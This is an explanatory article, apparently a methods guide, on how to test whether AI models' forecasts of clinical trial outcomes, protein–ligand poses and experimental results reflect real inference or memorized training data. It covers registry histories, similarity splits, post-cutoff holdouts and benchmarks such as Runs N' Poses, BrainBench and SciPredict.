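Earlier studies often used a single copy of the registry. Kavalci and Hartshorn (2023), in *Improving clinical trial design using interpretable machine learning*, trained a model on a copy from July 2022 and predicted early termination with an AUC of 0.80. One input was the number of trial sites, which sponsors can revise during a trial, so the score may partly reflect later updates.

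Carlisle (2022) warns in *Analysis of clinical trial registry entry histories* that researchers often treat registry entries as fixed. The registry's standard data service supplied only the latest version of each entry, so the paper introduces cthist, a free package for the R programming language that downloads the histories. The package reads the registry's web pages, so a tester should first check that it works with the current site.

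### Step two: ask the models to identify the trials

For the recognition probe, Fezzi showed the models each design without its title, registry number or enrolment. The models had to say whether they recognized the trial and, if so, give its registry number and outcome. Registry numbers have eight digits, so a model could not guess one from the design.

| Model | Trials it claimed to recognize | Exact registry number | Remembered outcomes that were correct |
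|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 604 | 468 (69%) | 87% |
| GPT-5.5 | 616 | 426 (63%) | 79% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 615 | 289 (43%) | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 671 | 313 (46%) | 72% |

The exact numbers are strong evidence that the models had learned about these trials. The models' claims to recognize trials are nearly worthless as evidence, since DeepSeek claimed to recognize all but one of the 672 trials for which it gave an answer.

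The remembered outcomes are weaker evidence than the registry numbers. About 75% of the trials ran to completion, so a model that always answered "completed" would have been right more often than DeepSeek. The models could also have guessed an outcome from a trial's design and reported it as a memory. Of the trials they remembered as stopped, between 30% (Claude) and 53% (DeepSeek) had run to completion.

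When the prompt left out enrolment, Claude's forecasts had an AUC of 0.919 on the trials it could identify and 0.849 on the rest. Memory may explain this gap, but well-known trials may also be easier to forecast. DeepSeek's forecasts were equally good on both groups. Claude still had an AUC of 0.819 on the 178 trials that no model could identify. Memory may have contributed to that score too, since failing the probe does not rule it out.

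### Step three: remove parts of the prompt

Fezzi then gave the models different parts of each record to find out which parts the forecasts depended on. The table shows the AUC for each version of the prompt.

| Prompt | Claude | GPT-5.5 | Gemini | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full record | 0.923 | 0.874 | 0.868 | 0.767 |
| Full record without enrolment | 0.899 | 0.844 | 0.828 | 0.716 |
| Registry number and title only | 0.887 | 0.835 | 0.813 | 0.717 |
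| Disease and treatments only | 0.870 | 0.810 | 0.783 | 0.734 |
| Eligibility rules only | 0.869 | 0.801 | 0.760 | 0.705 |

One prompt gave the models only a trial's registry number and title, and invited them to use anything they remembered. With this prompt, every model scored within 0.016 of its result on the full record minus enrolment. Adding the rest of the trial's design made no measurable difference. A sponsor would therefore have little reason to trust these forecasts as a guide to improving a trial's design.

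This does not prove that the models remembered the outcomes, because a cancer specialist could also make a fair forecast from the disease and treatment. The registry asks sponsors to name both in the title where possible, and forecasts based on those two facts alone had AUCs of 0.734 to 0.870.

In *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification*, Windisch (2026) asked three models whether each of 250 published cancer trials had met its main goal. The models were right for 79–88% of the trials when they saw only the title, and for 63–67% when they saw only the DOI, a permanent code for a journal article. Always answering "yes" would have scored 58.4%. A DOI contains no medical information, so the small gain over that score probably came from memory of the paper or from clues about the journal, since some journals publish more positive results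 than others.

Windisch also edited the abstracts to report the opposite result. The models followed the edited text with 96–99% accuracy, so memory rarely overrode a result stated in the prompt. A forecasting prompt contains no result, so memory has more room to influence the answer.

### Step four: date the outcome itself

A common way to test for memory is to group trials by when their results appeared in the registry. Fezzi used this method to show why it fails.

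| Results posted | Trials | Tree, all fields | Enrolment alone | Claude, full record | Claude, without enrolment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2022 | 295 | 0.789 | 0.739 | 0.949 | 0.915 |
| 2023–2024 | 243 | 0.735 | – | 0.908 | 0.887 |
| 2025 or later | 137 | 0.550 | 0.490 | 0.887 | 0.886 |

The argument that these AUCs show Claude did not rely on memory contains two mistakes. The argument is that the tree's score fell much further than Claude's even though the tree has no memory of outcomes, which suggests that the newer trials were harder to forecast.

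First, the models were already familiar with the newest group. Sponsors had posted results a median of 12 months after completion. All 675 trials had finished collecting data on their main outcome by 16 December 2025, about six months before Claude's training cutoff, and all but one had done so before GPT-5.5's cutoff of 1 December 2025. Claude gave the exact registry number for 66% of the trials in the newest group and 68% of those in the oldest. Its steady scores without enrolment are consistent with it remembering all three groups about equally well.

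The delay can be much longer than 12 months. The Code of Federal Regulations lets the sponsor of an unapproved drug postpone reporting trial results for up to two years by certifying that it is seeking approval or may do so later.

Second, the tree's score fell because the enrolment leak changed. In the oldest group, completed trials enrolled a median of 311 patients and stopped trials only 63, so a small number usually meant that a trial had stopped. The stopped trials in the newest group had run for longer and enrolled a median of 358 patients, compared with about 229 in the completed trials. The tree's decline therefore reflected the loss of this clue and could not serve as a control for difficulty.

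### Step five: score outcomes from after the cutoff

Fezzi next collected trials whose registry status first changed to completed or terminated on or after 1 December 2025. Fezzi removed those that did not concern cancer or were already in the main dataset, leaving 136 trials, of which 35 had stopped early. The prompts used the last version of each record before its status changed and left out enrolment.

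| Forecaster | AUC on the 675 original trials | AUC on 136 trials final from December 2025 | AUC on 43 trials final from July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.899 | 0.722 | 0.824 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.844 | 0.647 | 0.587 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.828 | 0.590 | 0.521 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.716 | 0.574 | 0.634 |
| Tree without enrolment | 0.556 | 0.566 | 0.507 |

On the 136 trials, Claude (95% confidence interval 0.636 to 0.804) and GPT-5.5 (0.546 to 0.743) did better than chance. The intervals for Gemini and DeepSeek included 0.5, the chance level. Claude led the tree by 0.156, but the interval for that difference ran from −0.007 to 0.305, so even the best model may have been no better than a simple statistical one.

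GPT-5.5's cutoff is December 2025. Claude's training data ran to June 2026, so it could have included the outcomes of 93 of the 136 trials. The other 43 trials became final in July or later, after every published cutoff (DeepSeek's developer does not publish one), and only 9 of them had stopped early. Each stopped trial therefore determined a ninth of the AUC, and moving one from the bottom of a model's ranking to the top would lower the score by 0.11.

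The drop from the original trials also does not measure how much memory had helped, because the new trials were different. Only the original sample was limited to trials with posted results. In 27 of the 136, the sponsor had finished collecting data on the main outcome before 2024, so the ending may have been predictable, or even public, long before the status changed. Fezzi repeated the test on 83 trials with more recent completion dates and found the same ranking of models.

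The latest trials also stopped for reasons that are hard to forecast from a medical design. An interim analysis of the data was the stated reason for only one of the nine stopped trials. The reasons given for the others were sponsor decisions, funding, recruitment or drug supply.

### Step six: compare models with different cutoffs

To separate difficulty from memory, Fezzi used the two-model comparison, with the 43 latest trials as the ones that neither model could have seen.

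| Models compared | Lead on trials only the first could have seen | Lead on trials neither could have seen | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT-5.5 | 0.010 | 0.237 | −0.227 (−0.447 to −0.042) |
| Claude and Gemini | 0.074 | 0.302 | −0.228 (−0.468 to 0.013) |
| Gemini and GPT-5.5 | −0.122 | −0.065 | −0.057 (−0.254 to 0.154) |

If memory explained a model's lead, the difference would be positive. All three differences were negative, so remembered outcomes probably do not explain why Claude did better than the other models. But the three results are not independent, because they all use the same 43 trials. If memory played no part, the difference should be close to zero, and −0.227 is far from zero. Chance or the unusual mix of trials probably exaggerated Claude's lead after July.

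The comparison also covers only the months just before a cutoff, when training data are sparse. Claude may still have relied heavily on memory for the 675 older trials.

Another study found a hint that an earlier Claude model was using memory. In *CT Open*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.5, which has a cutoff of August 2025, and two OpenAI models, o3-mini and GPT-5, whether trials had met their goals. Claude had the best score on four of six measures for trials with no public results before the end of January 2025, some of whose results it could have read. But it had the worst score on four of six for trials with no public results before the end of August 2025. Some of the gaps between the models' scores were smaller than one percentage point, so the evidence is weak.

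### What completion does not measure

In the registry, "completed" means that a trial ended normally, even if it showed that the drug does not work. Of the 434 stopped trials in Fezzi's full dataset, only 15.7% were stopped for the stated reason of efficacy or futility (a low chance of ever showing a benefit). Recruitment problems accounted for 28.1%, and administrative, business or funding reasons for 16.6%. Kavalci and Hartshorn similarly found that, across all diseases, recruitment problems accounted for about a third of the stops with a stated reason. The forecasts are therefore at least as much about how trials are run as about whether drugs work.

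When Fezzi counted only stops for efficacy or futility, the models ranked in the same order by AUC. But 94% of the remaining test trials had run to completion, and every model had a worse Brier score than a forecast that gave all trials the same probability. AUC does not show this because it depends only on the order of the forecasts. DeepSeek did worse than the constant forecast even with the original label, because it answered exactly 0 or 100 for 85% of trials.

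Testing forecasts of efficacy takes more work to establish when results first became public. *CT Open* is also a public platform that collects predictions before the results exist. To exclude trials with earlier results, Wang and colleagues used two language models with web search, a separate search engine and four databases of papers. They then checked 50 trials by hand, which could take two to four hours each. They found early results for only one, in a blurry photograph of a conference poster that the lead investigator had posted on LinkedIn.

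On the August 2025 set, the language models had no consistent advantage over simpler methods. Two statistical models scored 66–68% when predicting whether trials met their goals, compared with 58–59% for the three language models. When predicting whether one treatment was better than another, the language models scored 72–74%, compared with 62–68% for the statistical models.

### A checklist for other archives

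1. Define the outcome and find the first date on which anyone could have known it. Check that the label measures the ability of interest.
2. Compare the first and current versions of every input. Test whether each field, or the change in it, predicts the outcome by itself, and use only versions from before the outcome.
3. Ask each model for a detail that it could not guess, such as a registry number. Count exact answers and ignore claims of recognition.
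4. Repeat the test with only the item's name, and again with only its general subject. If the name alone works as well as the full prompt, the test has not shown that the model uses the evidence.
5. Before using a statistical model as a control, find out which inputs it depends on and whether their meaning changes over time.
6. Score outcomes from after each model's own cutoff. Report the number of cases with the rarer outcome, because a large total can hide a very small group.
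7. Compare models with different cutoffs, and report how many items the comparisons share.
8. Compare the probabilities with a constant forecast, and run the same prompts several times. Across six identical runs on 150 trials, DeepSeek's AUC ranged from 0.723 to 0.798.
9. Publish every prompt and reply, as Fezzi did, so that others can recheck the scores after a provider has replaced the model.

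## Why newer protein structures are not always new problems

A model cannot remember the result of a cancer trial that ended after its training cutoff. A protein structure released after the cutoff is also missing from the training data, but the Protein Data Bank (PDB) may contain an older, nearly identical structure. The model can then do well on a temporal holdout by reproducing the older structure with small changes. Testers who work with the PDB therefore also use a similarity split, which groups test items by how closely they resemble the training data, whatever their dates.

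### Predicting how a molecule binds to a protein

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Many drugs are small molecules that work by binding in a pocket of a protein. A molecule that binds this way is called a ligand, and the two together form a protein–ligand complex. The ligand's pose is its shape, position and orientation in the pocket. Knowing the pose helps chemists decide which parts of the molecule to change.

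Co-folding models such as AlphaFold 3, Chai-1 and Boltz-1 take a protein's amino-acid sequence and a ligand's chemical formula and predict the position of every atom in the complex at once. They start from random positions and refine them in steps, so each run gives a slightly different structure. Researchers often generate 25 structures and evaluate the one with the highest model confidence. Docking, an older approach, starts from a known structure of the protein and searches for the ligand pose that scores best under an approximate formula for the forces between the molecules.

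To score a prediction, researchers align the predicted pocket with the one found by experiment. They then measure the distance *d* between the predicted and true positions of each of the ligand's *N* atoms, usually ignoring hydrogen, and calculate the root-mean-square deviation:

RMSD = √[(*d*₁² + *d*₂² + … + *d*ₙ²) / *N*].

By the usual rule, a pose is correct if its RMSD is below 2 ångströms (Å). An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and two bonded carbon atoms are about 1.5 Å apart. A ligand with every atom 1 Å out of place has an RMSD of 1 Å and passes. If half the atoms are exactly right and the other half are 3 Å out of place, perhaps because one end of the molecule has flipped, the RMSD is about 2.1 Å and the prediction fails.

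### Complexes released after the cutoff

*Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* (Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026) introduced Runs N' Poses, a benchmark of 2,600 complexes that the PDB released after 30 September 2021, the training cutoff of AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Boltz-1 and Protenix. The team kept only X-ray structures that met its quality criteria, and kept just one when several similar proteins had the same ligands. It then compared the four models on the 2,311 ligands for which all of them produced a usable prediction.

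A successful prediction needed an RMSD below 2 Å and a score above 0.8 out of 1 for reproducing the distances between ligand and protein atoms. The second condition excluded a further 8.3% of predictions, in which the ligand's pose was right but the pocket around it was wrong.

For each test complex, the team searched the PDB for the most similar complex from before the cutoff, using the measure

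similarity = 100 × ligand overlap × pocket coverage.

To score ligand overlap from 0 to 1, a program superimposes the two ligands in their bound shapes and compares the space they fill and the positions of their chemical features, such as groups that can form hydrogen bonds. Pocket coverage is the share of amino acids around the test ligand that line up with amino acids around the older ligand.

In this invented example, 20 amino acids surround the test ligand:

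| Older complex | Ligand overlap | Pocket coverage | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar ligand in a related protein | 0.80 | 18 of 20 (0.9) | 72 |
| Nearly identical ligand in a distant relative | 0.95 | 4 of 20 (0.2) | 19 |
| Very different ligand in the same protein | 0.30 | 20 of 20 (1.0) | 30 |

The test complex gets the highest of these values, 72. Because the measure multiplies the two parts, an older complex counts as similar only if it has a similar ligand pose in a similar pocket.

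All four models were more successful on complexes more similar to the training data. Because 75% of the ligands had a similarity above 50, a test based only on dates would have consisted mostly of familiar problems. PoseBusters, an earlier benchmark, also consisted mostly of familiar problems, with 87% of its complexes above 50.

Škrinjar and colleagues present the success rates for each group as a graph, but *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026) later gave figures for the hardest group, where similarity ranges from 0 to 20. AlphaFold 3 succeeded on 26 of 90 ligands (28.9%), ESMFold2 on 25 (27.8%), Protenix on 19 (21.1%) and OpenDDE on 14 (15.6%). The margin of error for AlphaFold 3 is about 9 points either way, so its lead over the next two models could be due to chance.

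Scores for the whole benchmark are much higher. *Pearl* (2025), a report on a proprietary co-folding model, gives scores of 74.4% for AlphaFold 3 and 85.2% for Pearl. These figures use the best of five predictions and a different definition of success, so they can't be compared directly with the 28.9%. Walters, in *We Still Haven’t Found What We’re Looking For*, points out that Pearl's success rate also drops significantly on complexes unlike the training data.

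The sizes of the groups explain why a total score hides this problem. Polaris' *Runs N' Poses*, an online version of the benchmark, leaves out ligands with more than 100 similar ones in the training data:

| Similarity to training data | Test items | Share of the test |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | 76 | 3.7% |
| 20–30 | 106 | 5.1% |
| 30–40 | 149 | 7.2% |
| 40–50 | 272 | 13.1% |
| 50–60 | 301 | 14.5% |
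| 60–70 | 364 | 17.6% |
| 70–80 | 328 | 15.8% |
| 80–100 | 477 | 23.0% |

If a model doubled its success rate in the hardest group from 25% to 50%, its total score would rise by less than one point. A real system may have already improved by about this much. In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs (2026), which developed AlphaFold 3 with Google DeepMind, announced that its new system, IsoDDE, had more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on the hardest group. Clinical Laboratory International gives the success rates as 50% for IsoDDE and 23.3% for AlphaFold 3. Scientific American reports that the company is not sharing the system, so outsiders cannot repeat the test.

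### Why the unfamiliar complexes are harder

The unfamiliar complexes might be harder for any method. To check this, Škrinjar and colleagues gave a docking program each protein's true structure, with the pocket already shaped around the ligand. The program did about equally well at every level of similarity, so the unfamiliar ligands were no harder to place once the protein's shape was known.

The models mainly had difficulty predicting a new ligand pose in a familiar pocket. About nine in ten of their predictions had an accurate pocket, so errors in the protein usually did not explain their failures. In the 30–40 group, the test protein shared, on average, more than 60% of its sequence with the protein in the closest training complex.

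Boltz-2 has a training cutoff of 1 June 2023, so it had access to more than 25,000 PDB entries that Boltz-1 did not. The team compared the two models on complexes released after that date and measured the complexes' similarity to the structures available before each model's cutoff. The extra data moved more of the test complexes into the high-similarity groups, but Boltz-2 showed no discernible improvement on unfamiliar ones. A newer model's total score can therefore rise because more of the same test complexes resemble its training data.

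The benchmark's similarity measure is based on finding a similar ligand in a similar pocket, so it doesn't account for ligands that are familiar because they are common throughout the PDB, such as molecules resembling amino acids or nucleotides. Many of the successes in the low-similarity groups involved these ligands. Outside reviewers of the team's preprint, *Have protein-ligand cofolding methods moved beyond memorisation?* (2025), also noted that AlphaFold 3's developers had used structures from late 2021 to January 2023 to choose between versions of the model. So AlphaFold 3's scores on complexes from those months may be slightly too high.

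### New ligands in a well-studied protein

A large test on one protein seems to contradict these results. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* (Kim, Correy and colleagues, 2026) used unpublished structures from a project to develop drugs against Mac1, part of a protein in the virus that causes COVID-19. Of the 551 new ligands, 489 had structures clear enough to score. AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 each placed about 70% within 2 Å of their experimental positions, Boltz-2 placed 53%, and a docking program placed 40%.

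The team also compared each new ligand with the most similar one in the training data, using two measures of chemical similarity, one based on small fragments of the molecules and the other on the largest structure they share. Neither measure correlated meaningfully with AlphaFold 3's errors. Kim and colleagues concluded that co-folding can accurately predict the poses of ligands unlike those in the training data.

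However, both measures compare the ligands' chemical structures, not their poses. Two molecules can differ in most of their atoms and still have the same kind of ring in the same part of the pocket. Most of the Mac1 ligands belonged to four structural groups, and many contained a purine, a double ring that resembles part of the protein's natural partner. Up to 326 of the team's earlier Mac1 ligands were also public before the models' cutoffs. One peer reviewer wrote that the chemical comparison was "not sufficient to draw a conclusion" about memorization.

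AlphaFold 3 also often placed the ligand correctly even when it got the protein's shape wrong. It predicted only 4 of 19 cases in which the protein's backbone twists around the ligand, and none of 20 in which a loop swings open. The researchers called this "somewhat unsettling" in their replies to the reviewers of *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1-ligand complexes*, an earlier version of the paper. They suggested that the models may rely on familiar interactions, such as those of the purine ring, without modelling the physics of the whole complex.

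### Familiar protein families

The Mac1 study could not test whether familiarity with the protein matters, because all its ligands bind to the same protein. *MIRAGE* (Yazdani-Jahromi, Padhi and Garibay, 2026) examined this for predictions of binding strength. The study grouped proteins into families whose members share at least roughly 30% of their sequence, and counted each family's structures in a public collection that ends in 2019. It then calculated the correlation between predicted and measured binding strength.

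For Nesso-1, a recent co-folding model, the correlation was 0.45 higher in families with more than 300 structures than in families with only one. The researchers compared it with a random forest, a simpler model made of many decision trees, which they trained without any proteins from the family under test. The random forest's correlation was 0.08 lower in the large families. In families with five structures or fewer, the random forest had a correlation of 0.41, compared with 0.32 for Nesso-1. Within families of similar size, Nesso-1 did not do better on ligands that resembled known ones.

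This is good evidence that familiarity with the protein family matters, but it does not show that the models memorized anything. All the complexes in this part of the study date from 2019 or earlier, so Boltz-2, for example, could have trained on many of them. Large families might also be easier to predict for other reasons, and Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues say their design cannot separate these explanations.

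Another of their experiments shows how easily a tester could mistake missing information for memorization. They asked Boltz-2 to predict poses for 50 proteins from single-structure families and 50 from large ones. It succeeded on 2% of the first group and 66% of the second when given only each protein's own sequence. They then added an alignment of related sequences, which co-folding models normally receive and which contains clues about a protein's shape. Success rose to 46% in the first group and stayed at 66% in the second, so most of the original gap came from the missing alignment.

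The three studies are compatible if the models do best when the training data contain many ligands in the same pocket. This is the case for Mac1, where a new ligand can have an unfamiliar formula but still bind in a familiar way. The Runs N' Poses measure combines the ligand's pose with the pocket, so it captures this familiarity better than the chemical comparisons in the other two studies. But MIRAGE's main results concern binding strength, and errors in predicting strength may have different causes from errors in predicting poses.

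### Memorization or ordinary generalization

Škrinjar and colleagues conclude that the models "largely memorize ligand poses from their training data". The test structures were not in the training data, so the models are not recalling the test items themselves. A chemist would also start from the closest known complex, so success on similar complexes could reflect legitimate knowledge of the field. Three kinds of evidence help show how much a model can do beyond copying.

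Škrinjar and colleagues compared AlphaFold 3 with deliberate copying. They took the closest training complex, placed the new ligand over the old one and adjusted it to remove collisions with the protein. Judged by RMSD alone, this method came close to AlphaFold 3 in the groups with high similarity to the training data, so success in those groups is weak evidence that a model does more than copy. The comparison somewhat favors the copying method, because the researchers used the true pose to find the closest training complex.

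Testers can also change a test item so that the familiar answer becomes wrong. Kim and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Masters and colleagues that altered proteins so that bulky amino acids filled the binding pocket. Co-folding models still placed the ligand there with high confidence, although it could not fit. Walters found a similar error in unaltered proteins. Boltz-2 put most ligands that bind at unusual sites into the protein's main pocket, typically 10 to 20 Å from the correct position. The PDB has many more examples of ligands in main pockets than at unusual sites.

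The most direct test is to retrain the model without the similar complexes and see whether it still succeeds. This is expensive, and outsiders cannot do it for a proprietary model. Comparing Boltz-1 and Boltz-2 is a cheaper substitute, but the two models differ in more than their data.

The evidence does not suggest that these models only copy. *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* (Hasyim, 2026) used a method that finds rare structures among Boltz-2's possible outputs. The model produced physically reasonable changes in shape but favoured shapes close to those in its training data. Similarity to the training data is also an imperfect guide to success. *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* (Broster, Popovic and colleagues, 2026) found that agreement among a model's 25 predictions was a better indicator of whether it was right than any of three similarity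 measures, including the one from Runs N' Poses.

### How to build a similarity split

1. Apply the date rule first. A similarity split does not replace it, because an item from before the cutoff may itself be in the training data.
2. Decide what an older item would have to share with the test item to give away its answer, and build the measure from that. Škrinjar and colleagues found that a common rule, which treats proteins as new if they share less than 40% of their sequence, missed many complexes with the same pocket and binding mode.
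3. Compare every test item with all the training data and record its closest match. If the training data are private, use everything in the archive from before the cutoff.
4. Choose the groups before looking at any scores, and report the number of items in each. With 76 items and a success rate of 25%, the margin of error is about 10 points either way.
5. Check whether a few large clusters of related test items determine the result. One cluster in Runs N' Poses has 171 structures of a single viral protein. The team repeated its analysis with one complex from each cluster and found the same trend.
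6. In every group, also score a method that copies the closest training item and a method that has not learned from the training data. The first shows how far copying can go, and the second shows whether the groups differ in difficulty.
7. Report each group separately, and recalculate the similarities for any model with a later cutoff.

The Runs N' Poses measure uses the true pose, so a tester can calculate it only after the experiment. To judge in advance whether to trust a prediction, a tester needs a measure based on the inputs alone, or a check such as whether repeated predictions agree.

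### Measuring similarity between texts

The same procedure works for papers and trials, but similarity is harder to define because texts have no coordinates to superimpose. For the invented heart-failure trial, the most informative older item would be a trial of another SGLT2 inhibitor in similar patients. But the new trial's abstract might share more phrases with that of a diabetes trial of the same drug, so a search for matching words could return the diabetes trial instead.

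Software that compares meaning can find semantic duplicates, but its scores have no fixed scale. It may also rate two abstracts as nearly identical when they report opposite results.

A tester can instead divide the question into parts, as Škrinjar and colleagues did with the ligand and the pocket. For a trial, the parts could be the type of drug, the patients and the main outcome. Suppose an older trial tested the same class of drug (1.0) in fairly similar patients (0.8) but measured only a related outcome (0.5). The similarity is then 100 × 1.0 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 40. These values are judgements, so the tester should have specialists rate a sample of pairs without seeing the model's scores, then check that the measure agrees with their ratings.

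The copying method can also be used for text, by predicting that each new trial will have the same result as its closest predecessor. If copying is right 70% of the time and the model is right 71% of the time, the test has not shown that the model infers anything from the new trial's design. The groups will be less reliable than those for proteins, because an item with no close match in the archive may have one elsewhere in a language model's training data.

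## Predicting the results of experiments

Some tests give a model a study's background and method and ask what the researchers found. A model can score well without having seen the answer by copying a similar earlier study, picking up clues in the wording, or learning what kinds of results journals publish.

### BrainBench

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt et al., 2024) introduced BrainBench, an early test of this kind. Neuroscientists wrote second versions of abstracts that the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2023, changing the result but not the background or methods. For example, they swapped the roles of two brain regions or changed "decreases" to "increases". The test has 200 pairs made this way, plus 100 in which GPT-4 wrote the second version. The task is to pick the original from each pair, so guessing scores 50%.

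The models did not answer in words. The team calculated the perplexity of each version, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text, and counted the version with the lower perplexity as the model's choice. For a text of *t* tokens, where *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gives to token *i* after reading the earlier ones,

perplexity = exp[−(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₜ) / *t*].

If the average log probability is −2.00 for the original and −2.02 for the altered version, the perplexities are 7.39 and 7.54, and the model gets the item right.

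Fifteen models averaged 81.4%, compared with 63.4% for 171 neuroscientists. Counting only answers from people in the top fifth of self-rated expertise on an item raised the human score to 66.2%. Item difficulty correlated only weakly between models and people (0.15), but strongly between one model and another (0.75). The models therefore seem to use different information than the experts do, possibly subtle patterns in the literature or subtle clues in the text.

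To look for such clues, the team showed the models only the sentences that differed between the two versions. Accuracy dropped sharply, so awkward editing within those sentences cannot explain the whole score. The other sentences may still contain clues. Researchers write the background after they know the result, and usually choose background that leads up to it. An edit can also clash with a later sentence. The team warned GPT-4 about this in its instructions, with an example in which the phrase "this decrease" reveals the original word.

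The check for memorization was weaker. It compared each text's perplexity with how far zlib, a compression program, could shrink the text. If a model predicts a text well but zlib compresses it poorly, the model may have memorized it. The Gettysburg Address showed this pattern and BrainBench did not. But in models with known training data, scientific articles scored about the same whether or not they were in that data. The check could detect a famous speech that appears many times in the training data, but probably not a paper that appears once. The team also found that accuracy was no higher on papers from January 2023 than on papers from October, although a test of 200 items could miss a moderate difference.

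A small model gives better evidence. Luo, Sun and Love (2024), in *Matching domain experts by training from scratch on domain knowledge*, trained a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 only on neuroscience publications from 2002 to 2022. With a tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) designed for neuroscience, it scored 63% on BrainBench, with a margin of error of about 7 points either way. It clearly beat chance and did about as well as the experts. It could not have read the 2023 papers used in BrainBench, so matching the experts does not require remembering the outcomes. The experiment does not show whether the larger models' extra 18 points came from broader knowledge, better use of clues or exposure to the papers.

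*Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) found that models trained on reversed text also did well on BrainBench. This result and the small model's score suggest that statistical patterns in the literature account for much of the performance. These patterns can include habits of scientific writing as well as legitimate knowledge of the field.

*Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* later used BrainBench's GPT-4 items to study how to combine human and model judgments, because the models' lead over people was smaller on those items. Most newer tests of prediction don't require models to spot an altered abstract.

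### SciPredict

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can predict the outcome of an experiment from a description of it. Its 405 tasks come from 33 subfields of physics, chemistry and biology. Some are multiple-choice, some require a number within an accepted range, and some require a written prediction, which a grader compares with up to ten criteria. Specialists extracted the setup and measurements from each paper and wrote the question. Each task took about 18 hours and cost about $830 to prepare.

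The 15 models scored between 14% and 26%, and a separate group of experts scored about 20%. Accuracy was generally highest on multiple-choice questions and lowest on numerical ones. These scores are not comparable with BrainBench's, because a random guess is unlikely to match a numerical or written answer.

Models differed most from experts in knowing when to trust a prediction. Sehwag and colleagues asked both to rate how feasible it was to predict each outcome without doing the experiment. The experts were right about 5% of the time when they gave the lowest ratings and about 80% when they gave the highest. The models were right about 20% of the time whatever their rating. A laboratory could therefore act on the experts' most confident predictions, but it could not use the models' ratings to tell which of their predictions were good. The lack of a link between the models' ratings and their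 accuracy is also mild evidence against widespread recall, since a model that remembered a result would probably rate it as easy to predict.

The papers' publication dates don't rule out recall for every model tested. All the papers appeared after 31 March 2025, which the team describes as later than the models' cutoffs, but Claude Opus 4.5 has a cutoff of August 2025, so its training data could include papers from the first few months after that date. Newer models may score higher, but a fair test of them would need newer papers.

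The background information may also contain hints. Adding relevant facts that specialists had selected from earlier studies to the prompt raised accuracy by about 3 points on average, while background that the models wrote for themselves often lowered accuracy. The specialists had already read the results, so their choice of facts could point towards the answer. A cleaner test would use background chosen by someone who had seen only the method.

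### Experiments in social science

In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans. The experiments were preregistered, meaning the researchers who ran them had recorded their plans in advance. The team gave GPT-4 a description of an imaginary participant and the text that real participants had read, and asked how that person would respond. They took the difference between the average simulated responses in two conditions as the predicted effect of the treatment.

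In an earlier version of the study, the correlation between GPT-4's predictions and the actual results was 0.85 across 476 effects, and 0.90 for unpublished studies, which could not have been in its training data. The final version, by Ashokkumar and colleagues in *Nature* (2026), covers 469 effects and nearly 120,000 participants. Correlations were again high for studies that had not been published or posted by the model's cutoff.

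The unpublished studies are a strong control because GPT-4 could not have read their results, and because including them reduces the bias towards positive findings. GPT-4's accuracy is therefore hard to explain by memory of outcomes, but it could still come from knowledge of the field, since social scientists often test similar messages on similar questions.

Predicted effects can correlate highly with the true effects and still be the wrong size. If the true effects are 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is 1. The economist Bickley notes that GPT-4 predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. Combining its forecasts with human forecasts worked better than using either alone.

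Mixing many studies can also raise a correlation, because a model can score higher by predicting which topics produce larger effects. The *Nature* paper included a second set of 15 megastudies, large experiments that each compare many treatments. Correlations were lower for this set, though still similar to those of expert forecasters. They may be lower because treatments within a megastudy are more alike and so harder to rank.

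Even a new experiment can use materials that a model has seen before. In *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) slightly reworded 30 moral scenarios from earlier research and compared the ratings of people and models. The changes made the models' ratings significantly less similar to people's, by an amount that varied from model to model. A tester who wants to predict human responses should therefore reword any standard scenarios and collect new human answers to the reworded versions.

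Other studies give a mixed picture:

- Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, compared forecasts for one large study of emotions, gender and social perceptions. The correlation with the actual effects was 0.89 for GPT-4, 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5. This was a single study, so the effects were related to one another.
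- Lehr et al. (2024) found that ChatGPT could simulate known results but had little success with highly novel data.
- *The AI interviewer* describes an attempt by Cui and colleagues to replicate 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4. The model reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another.

The low figure for interactions suggests that GPT-4 is better at predicting whether a treatment works than under what conditions it works. But interactions are also harder to measure, so more of the original findings about them may have been wrong.

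Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, improved models' predictions for studies outside the training set by training them on 2.9 million individual responses from 210 experiments.

### Published results in machine learning

In machine learning, a tester can ask which of two methods will do better on a set of benchmarks. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected 1,585 such pairs from conference papers and left the results out of the descriptions. At least one method in each pair appeared after GPT-4.1's cutoff of June 2024. The team considered BrainBench too easy, noting that a small fine-tuned model scored over 80% on it.

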